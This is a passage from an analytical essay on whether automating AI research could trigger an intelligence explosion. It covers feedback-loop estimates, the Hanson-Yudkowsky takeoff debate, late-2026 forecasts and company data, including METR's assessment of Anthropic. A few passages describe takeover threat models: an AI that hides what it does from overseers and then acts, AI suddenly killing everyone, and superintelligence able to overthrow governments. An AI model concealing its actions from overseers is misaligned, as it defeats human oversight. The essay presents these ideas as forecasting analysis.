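| Training gains that don't depend on the size of the run | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The estimate in the first row measures the relevant quantity, since the compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers each chip can support, but it comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half. The last row matters most if the stock of chips stops growing, because gains that depend on ever larger runs would then end.

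The comfortable margin for capability is more doubtful than Tadepalli allows, because it assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a research direction may take a good scientist an afternoon, yet it could be harder for AI than a month of programming. With a few short tasks like this, the time horizon would no longer predict the human-only share. The model also never reaches full automation, and it leaves out the chips that experiments need, which Tadepalli acknowledges may be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

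Uneven automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute a model needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45%, and eliminating it reduces the total by only 50%. A ceiling on performance has the same effect, since code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed can get only twice as fast. A few months of rapid gains would therefore be weak evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

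The most useful measure of efficiency is how quickly the leading companies' own models are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, and the most useful measure of capability is a list of research tasks showing how automated each one is. Anthropic has compiled such a list, with 378 categories weighted by staff time, but has published only the totals.

### Time that extra labour cannot buy

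During a training run of three months or more, a company can plan its next model, but it can't use the model in training to help with that work. Delays this long might keep an otherwise strong feedback loop from producing years of progress in months.

Companies have two main ways around long training runs. They can keep training a model after the main run, which brings some gains without waiting for a new model. They can also use better algorithms to reach the same capability with a shorter run. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%, which would save less than a day on a three-month run.

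Larger time savings would mean training with less computation. A one-month run provides a third of the computation of a three-month run on the same chips, so the company needs algorithms three times as efficient just to produce an equally good model. At a threefold gain per year, roughly the historical rate, that takes a year. If research were going ten times as fast, it would take about five weeks. To shorten the run to a month and also give the new model the equivalent of three times as much training, the company needs a ninefold gain, because the first threefold gain only makes up for the shorter run.

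Eth and Davidson consider long training runs and fixed computing power the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, but they find the workarounds plausible enough that such an explosion could still happen. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how far the workarounds can go and that direct evidence is lacking.

Experiments that build on one another's results also take time, no matter how many researchers a company has. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers speed up only the work that a company can split into different useful tasks and do at the same time.

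Companies already have the records to show how much this matters. For each new model, they could report how many days they spent on experiments, the main training run and later improvements, and how much each stage added to the model's performance. The workarounds would be working if cycles got shorter while the gain per cycle stayed the same, but not if the gain shrank in proportion.

### How strong the whole loop is now

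Cunningham and colleagues judged the present loop too weak to sustain acceleration. They based this on the product of three numbers, which would have to exceed 1 for acceleration to be sustained. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Link in the loop | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort | 1% |
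| Rise in research effort from one more point on the index | Unknown |
| Points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient | 6.5 |

A model that scores one point higher makes the company's research more productive by an unknown amount, which has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Shortages of chips or human labour would reduce the gain, since a better model helps less if researchers are waiting for something else.

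Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic introduced its coding agent. Over that period, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the true gain was probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only part of what research needs.

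This is the most direct attempt to measure the loop, but the data are too uncertain to show that its current value of 9% is below the 15% threshold. That threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already exceed that. But since companies began running large numbers of coding agents, research effort has probably grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold.

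The 9% is also an average, so it understates the loop's current strength if the loop is getting stronger. Gains of 3% for each of the first eight points and 15% for each of the next eight would produce nearly the same fourfold total, but the loop would now be at the threshold. A randomised trial that gave some researchers the newest model and others the previous one would measure the current value directly.

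### Software loops and hardware loops

All of these limits loosen as the number of chips grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips increases about 3.3-fold a year. AI could speed up this growth by designing better chips or by automating the factories that make them.

The hardware loops are much slower than the software loop because they involve years of manufacturing and construction, but they may be more likely to sustain accelerating progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the rough odds that each loop could do so alone at 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. One likely reason is that the hardware loops supply compute, which the software loop may lack. Chip production also depends less on new ideas, since a second factory built to the same plans still doubles output.

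Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can accelerate it together. Suppose that 10% better software speeds up software research by 6% and chip research by 5%, and that 10% better chips speed up chip research by 6% and software research by 5%. If only one of the two improves, a 10% gain speeds up its research by only 6%, so its percentage growth rate falls. If both improve by 10%, research on each speeds up by about 11%, which is more than the 10% gain, so their percentage growth rates rise.

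In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analysed networks of this kind, in which progress in one field of research helps the others. They added an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation didn't overturn the result as long as the share of automated tasks rose fast enough.

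The six-year figure is best read as showing how much small contributions from other fields can add, since real growth can't become infinite and six years is only enough time for a few rounds of factory building. The result also depends heavily on the condition about the speed of automation, and as Chan and colleagues observe, nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest.

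The economic loop also has weak points. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their spending, and Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that the economy will grow too slowly to keep financing ever larger budgets. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But even if a software explosion stalled because experiments had used up all the available computing, AI research could speed up again when the next chip factories and data centres opened.

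## Sudden event or gradual process

A software explosion that stalled for lack of chips and resumed when new factories opened would come in bursts, which makes it hard to call either an event or a process. Futurists have long argued about which of the two to expect, but the argument covers four separate questions:

- Does AI ability jump, or does it rise along a smooth curve?
- How long does the transition take?
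- Does one project pull far ahead, or does the whole economy advance together?
- Does crossing some threshold start it?

Almost any combination of answers is possible. If AI ability doubled every day and a half for three weeks, it would rise about 16,000-fold, yet an engineer measuring it every hour would see gains of about 2% and no jump. A minister on holiday for those three weeks would miss the whole transition. A single discovery could also double a model's ability overnight, and businesses might still take thirty years to make full use of it. Smooth change can also cross a threshold, as it did when the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining.

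Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. People used to call this a slow takeoff, a name the post argues is misleading.

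### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise.

Yudkowsky expected one AI system to gain the ability to rewrite itself and get far ahead of everyone else. As an analogy, he noted that human and chimpanzee brains share most of their design, but only humans built cities and reactors, and they did so without trading brain improvements with other apes. He also argued that a process that feeds its output back into its own design should either die out or grow explosively, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. But steady growth is possible under a wider range of conditions than he claimed, since returns close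 to the threshold of 1, or a minimum generation time, can keep growth fairly steady for a long time.

Hanson expected many firms to advance together by trading partial improvements, as they have throughout economic history. He noted that people use tools to improve other tools, and that occasionally a group of tools improves itself especially fast, in what he called a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually die down quickly, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His imaginary company, UberTool, plans to keep a storm going in private until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

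The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By Hanson's account, the team was decades ahead and had the right plan, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because most tools also depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

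In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky replied that better tools had not changed the brains of Engelbart's team, so the feedback was weak. That distinction is reasonable, but another matters more today. Engelbart lacked an outside community to supply Hanson's thousands of small insights, while a company with millions of AI researchers might produce them internally. That depends on how well large numbers of AI agents work together and how many experiments they can run.

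Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. The lead tends to grow if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to shrink if competitors share standards, need one another's products or can find out what the leader is doing. Hanson thought the first form of life had eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information had begun to leak.

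Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. The two men disagreed more about how strong each factor would be in AI than about which factors matter.

Recent testimony supports Hanson's view on leaks. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano argues that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. If he is right about their security, one company could start a very fast takeoff and still fail to keep the result to itself. But a thief would need enough chips to run the stolen system, so the theft would not necessarily make the two sides equal.

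### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson's other evidence came from the growth of the world economy, which he divided into eras with roughly constant doubling times.

| Era | Doubling time of the economy | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 280-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | 60-fold |
| A further era, if the pattern continues | About three weeks to three months | 60-fold to 280-fold |

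The doubling times in the last row are fifteen years divided by each of the earlier speed-ups. An economy that doubled every three months would grow 16-fold in a year, and one that doubled every three weeks would grow more than 100,000-fold. Hanson's position is thus gradual only in the sense that many firms would share in the growth, which would be faster than any in history.

Two past speed-ups are very little evidence for a third, and the figures for prehistory depend on rough guesses about population. The pattern also does not show when a new era would begin or whether AI would cause it. For the whole economy to double in three weeks, machines would have to build copies of themselves, their factories and their power supplies at that pace. If construction still took years, AI research could accelerate enormously without starting Hanson's next era.

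Yudkowsky objected to the choice of examples when Hanson asked what would justify a bet on UberTool. He replied that farming set too low a standard, and that the company would need an innovation comparable to animal or human brains. Someone who takes economic eras as the precedent will expect growth to spread through trade, while someone who starts from brains will expect one kind of mind to outpace the rest. Hanson acknowledged that the answer depends on which features of the past one treats as relevant. There are so few cases that more historical data will probably not settle the question.

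### Christiano's test

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano proposed a test based on statistics that economists already collect. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

The research group AI Impacts looked for past breaks in this pattern, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only ancient ones, including a probable one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. The estimates for those millennia are poor, but they suggest that such breaks have happened, though rarely.

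Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI systems would come before incredibly powerful ones and would already do enough useful work to transform the world. He thought the dispute was mostly about this earlier period, since both sides expected superintelligence itself to have dramatic effects. He answered the argument from human brains by saying that evolution did not select chimpanzees for running an economy, so their inability to do it shows little about a technology that engineers improve for that purpose.

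In 2021, Yudkowsky replied that output could look normal until the end. He expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, without a period of rapid growth in between. He gave two main reasons:

1. Regulation and slow institutions limit how much an invention affects the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but trials and approvals take far longer, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference.
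2. Small improvements can have large effects. An AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing might behave well to avoid being caught, while one able to hide everything could act. The two would be close together on a graph of ability but would have very different consequences.

Yudkowsky accepted that every advanced system would have a slightly weaker predecessor, but he denied that the predecessor would have nearly as much impact. He pointed out that chimpanzees share almost all of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world.

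His first reason is well supported, because companies and governments often take years to adopt new technology. Output is therefore a poor measure of what AI can do, but that doesn't mean AI's abilities will improve suddenly. His second reason is the stronger claim, and the main evidence for it is a single evolutionary transition, which no engineer guided. AI companies constantly test their systems and invest in whatever makes them more useful, so they have a better chance than evolution did of finding valuable intermediate stages.

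Mathematics offers a recent example that partly fits both views. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Each stage followed a weaker one, as Christiano would expect. But the effect on research mathematics was concentrated near the end, because a model that can only solve school problems produces no new theorems, however steadily it improves. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that the advances of October 2026 alone surpassed those of the previous decade.

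The economy could respond in a similar way. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts small, it can grow quickly for a long time with little effect on the total, and then dominate it within a short period.

The table shows two versions of this. World output starts at 100, of which AI produces 2, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

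| Year | World output if AI production grows tenfold a year | World output if it grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 121 | 107 |
| 2 | 304 | 122 |
| 3 | 2,107 | 161 |
| 4 | About 20,000 | 272 |
| 5 | About 200,000 | 600 |

AI production grows smoothly whether it rises tenfold or threefold a year. With tenfold growth, world output more than doubles in a single year without a four-year doubling beforehand, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. With threefold growth, the four-year doubling comes first and the takeoff is slow. The border is about 3.2-fold growth a year. The threefold growth in AI companies' revenue is close to that, although revenue is only a rough guide to what AI adds to world output.

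Hanson's next era falls on the fast side. Even at its slowest, the economy would double every three months, and a new sector that grew at that pace from the start would grow 16-fold a year. Hanson argued for gradual, widely shared growth in 2008, but the economy he described could fail a test for slow takeoff.

World output is also a blunt measure, because even an enormous difference in what AI can do may barely change it. Suppose that people spend half their money on goods that AI can make cheaper and half on goods that it can't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same money buys about 1.8 times as much of the original mix. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys only about twice as much.

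### Days, years or decades

The words "fast" and "slow" had other meanings before Christiano's test. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarises it, calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A three-week takeoff falls between the first two classes. Christiano would call a takeoff with one four-year doubling of output slow, but it would probably be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

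Writers also start and stop the clock at different points.

| Whose account | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's three classes | Roughly human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes to days, months or years, or decades or centuries |
| Vinge | The first superhuman intelligence | The "Post-Human era" | A day or two, or a month or two |
| Davidson | AI that can do 20% of jobs | AI that can do all jobs | About three years |

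Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any technical revolution so far, because it involved an "intellectual runaway". He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He argued for this speed by analogy with the rise of humankind, and gave no calculation to show that the transition would take days or months.

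Yet Vinge also expected a long approach with visible symptoms. Machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, truly productive work would fall to an ever smaller elite, and new ideas would spread faster. He thought people might come to regard the singularity as commonplace and still be greatly surprised when it happened. His account combines decades of gradual change with a threshold and a very short transition, so selective quotation can make him appear to support either view.

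Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put much more weight on gradual change in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that "the takeoff has started" and that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He said scientists were already using AI to find better ways of building AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected people to adapt, as they had to ChatGPT, and thought living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He wrote that progress always looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back, but is one smooth curve.

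The change could still be fast. In the same essay, Altman considered AI that does a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. The latter is 120 times the normal pace, far more than Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion requires. At that pace, about two weeks of research would match the progress made between 2020 and 2025. People got used to that progress over five years, but this is weak evidence that they would find the same amount manageable in two weeks. Altman used "gentle" to describe how he expected the change to feel, and he had a commercial interest in describing it that way.

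By August 2026, some company leaders were using "singularity" for a threshold they thought they had already reached. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This threshold is much lower than Vinge's, since AI can speed up AI research a little without being smarter than a person. Someone could accept that machines have crossed it and still expect superintelligence to be decades away.

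### A single mind or a city of agents

In the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all have positions at Google, call the picture of a single titanic, self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, so that intelligence grows "like a city".

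As part of their argument, they describe earlier intelligence explosions as changes in how minds worked together, without upgrades to individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand the accounts' role in the economy, but the system as a whole worked better than he could have.

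They also draw on experiments with reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often produce something like a debate, in which they question and correct their own reasoning from different perspectives. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. The pattern emerged when training rewarded correct answers, although nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves.

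This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence against a single dominant system, because all the voices come from one model. The same problem arises with separate agents. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that copies itself, gives each copy part of a problem and then combines the results. Ten thousand such copies form a society in one sense, but if one company owns them all and runs them on its own chips, they are also a single project of the kind that worried Yudkowsky.

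A city of agents could also grow very fast. Language and writing took thousands of years to change human life, partly because people had to learn them and pass them on, but a company can copy an agent in seconds. The article therefore leaves the duration of the transition open and is mainly about who or what takes part in it. Evans and colleagues argue that governments preoccupied with a single machine will try to prevent something that may never exist, when they should be designing institutions in which AI systems check one another. Such institutions usually take years to set up, so the proposal would be much easier to carry out in a slow takeoff.

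### Forecasts in November 2026

Several well-known commentators stated their expectations in November 2026, after the surge in mathematics. Patel said on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

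Patel mainly argues that AI research suits current systems better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is only part of that, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. His example is the Transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, since the important ideas were already available and only needed combining. A very persistent system that knows a lot about neighbouring fields might find many such combinations.

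The example benefits from hindsight. In 2015 researchers had many other combinations of ideas to choose from, and they would have needed an experiment to test each one. If chips for experiments are the bottleneck, generating plausible combinations faster helps less than Patel suggests.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also calls the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work "totally wrong", because current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. Together, his views imply that AI could master AI research while still mediocre at office work. Output would then stay close to its normal path until late in the process, as Yudkowsky predicted, even if AI's ability rose smoothly.

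Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that they differed mainly over the probability of an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

| | Explosion before 2029 | Expectations for automation |
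|---|---|---|
| Erdil | About 20% (10–20% in the discussion itself) | Median of 2040 for full automation |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50% | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

Erdil traced the difference to the software loop. Kokotajlo thinks that better AI systems could keep finding large improvements on a fixed pool of chips and data, enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability. They disagree on two factual questions, the returns to research and how far labour can replace chips, but they agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge. Erdil is not sceptical about the eventual outcome, since his median for full automation is only fourteen years away.

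Christiano's position had also moved. In November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, unless companies slowed down. World output has not yet doubled over any four-year period. If this scenario came true and the new systems quickly doubled output, the takeoff would count as fast by the test he had proposed to express his belief in a slow one. He could still be right about output if such systems took several years to spread through the economy. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described a decade earlier.

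The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* (2026) that a 2027 without superintelligence would not refute these forecasts, but that the forecasters should still lose some credibility. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose someone gives 50% credence each to Christiano's one-in-three chance for the coming year and to a one-in-twenty chance, which is roughly Erdil's yearly rate. Their credence in Christiano's forecast should fall to about 41% if the year passes without superintelligence, and rise to about 87% if superintelligence arrives.

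### Facts, words and what would count as evidence

Some of these disputes are mostly about definitions, such as whether three years is "slow", whether the singularity has already begun, and whether a thousand copies of one model are one mind or many. Altman could call six months of progress gentle and Vinge could call the same six months abrupt, even if they agreed on what had happened.

Other disputes are about facts, and future observations could favour one side.

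| Dispute | Evidence for a sudden event | Evidence for a gradual process |
|---|---|---|
| Jump or smooth curve | One new system gains several years' worth of the previous trend, on many different measures | New systems stay close to the trend |
| Short or long transition | World output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling | World output grows by about 19% a year for four years |
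| One project or many | The leader's advantage keeps widening | Rivals match each advance within months, and firms trade improvements |
| Threshold or none | The pace changes sharply when AI takes over the last research tasks | The pace rises steadily as AI takes over more tasks |

The first row requires many measures because a single measure can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. For example, the number of tasks per failure shoots up as a system nears perfect reliability, even if its failure rate falls steadily.

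A doubling of economic output in four years would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, and people would have time to act on it. Continued growth of 3% a year is much weaker evidence either way, because Yudkowsky expects normal growth until the end and Christiano expects it until powerful systems are in wide use. Evidence that Yudkowsky was right might come only when it was too late to act on it.

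The size of the leader's advantage could give an earlier warning, but outsiders can measure it only from systems that companies release or let others test. A company that followed UberTool's plan would keep its best tools for its own researchers, and its public products might look no better than its competitors' while its lead grew.

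## What AI development up to late 2026 shows

Companies use their newest AI systems on their own research before outsiders can test them, so most evidence about the loop comes from the companies. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on AI's part in their research, and METR, the evaluator behind the time horizon, examined Anthropic's internal data. The figures measure three quantities that people often confuse:

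- the share of research work that AI does
- how much faster researchers work with AI's help
- how much faster AI systems improve

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight of them spent programming. If AI writes 100% of the code but the researcher needs eight weeks to check it, the project still takes ten weeks. If writing and checking the code together take one week, the project takes three weeks. But if the researcher then has to wait seven weeks for chips to run the experiments, the company's models improve no sooner than before.

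### The share of work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The measure counts lines, so a thousand lines of routine clean-up count for more than ten lines that contain a new idea.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers research and development as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other work records to grade the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at this level rose from 1% in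 March 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

The jump from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how suddenly Claude improved. A task counts only when AI can do most of it, so many similar tasks can start to count within a few months even if AI improves steadily.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff until June, but by mid-August worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. An agent may achieve much more or much less in eight hours than a person does. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

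At Google DeepMind, AI writes more than 75% of production code. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) reports that the company fully delegated 11.9% of code changes to agents in September. People still had to edit the other 88% or so.

| Company | Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
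| Anthropic | Research and development that AI led, with high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | Below 1 before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes fully delegated to agents | 7.5%, April 2026 | 11.9%, September 2026 |

We can infer little about speed from these shares. Suppose that the 26% of Anthropic's work that AI leads takes no human time, that another 64% goes twice as fast, and that the last 10% doesn't speed up. All the work then takes 42% as long as before, so researchers work 2.4 times as fast. If the 64% goes only 1.2 times as fast, they work 1.6 times as fast.

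### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might work less than twice as fast even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models and found that an eightfold increase in code implied a more than twofold speed-up in all of them. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful as before, which is the point in dispute, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

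Surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model estimated around 12 times as much on average.

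METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own survey of technical workers, METR asked separately about speed and the value of what they produced, but warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Someone who uses AI to build a tool they would never have built otherwise has produced more, but the project they care about may be no closer to completion.

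Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up more strictly. The company would have to be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay says Anthropic had probably not reached this level. It also gives a rough guess that labour would have to become about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

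*My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar adjustment, estimating that engineers working 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, research also needs chips for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of better models. Both guesses roughly fit a rule in which the speed of progress is proportional to the speed of labour raised to the power of 0.43. Under that rule, researchers working 12 times as fast would make progress about 2.9 times as fast. The rule rests on only two guesses, both by Ryan Greenblatt, but it illustrates how a very large speed-up for individuals can produce only a modest one for the company. One reason, seen at Anthropic, is that there is so much new code that human review has become a bottleneck.

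### Whether AI can choose the experiments

If AI only carried out other people's ideas, the supply of good ideas would eventually limit the pace of research. AI is strongest at carrying out ideas. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

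Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

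The researcher had made a mistake at every one of these moments, which favours the models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time. The test is better for measuring improvement between models than for determining whether they have better judgement than people.

AI agents had more independence in a safety project that Anthropic described in April 2026. The project tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the agents proposed and ran every experiment. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had written the scoring rules and chosen the problem, and Anthropic gives the job of deciding which problems are worth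 working on to its most senior staff. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR published it on 5 November after about 11 weeks of work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of the method at length. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

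For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Their scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result was affected by unreleased models, three of which Anthropic had completed between July and October. An earlier estimate that left out the newest models had put the acceleration at 1.7. People who can test only public models may therefore be late to notice a change in pace.

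METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

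Epoch AI's *Our latest work* supports the first of these worries. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that held the top scores on its capabilities index.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the speed-up, around 80% by its uncertain estimate, to AI's help with research. On that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, other causes alone would have made it 1.2 times as fast. METR thought those other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Staff said that AI helped mainly as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

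Readers can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from a report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

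METR has some independence from the companies it studies. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration of its AI development. So companies do not always exaggerate how much AI speeds them up.

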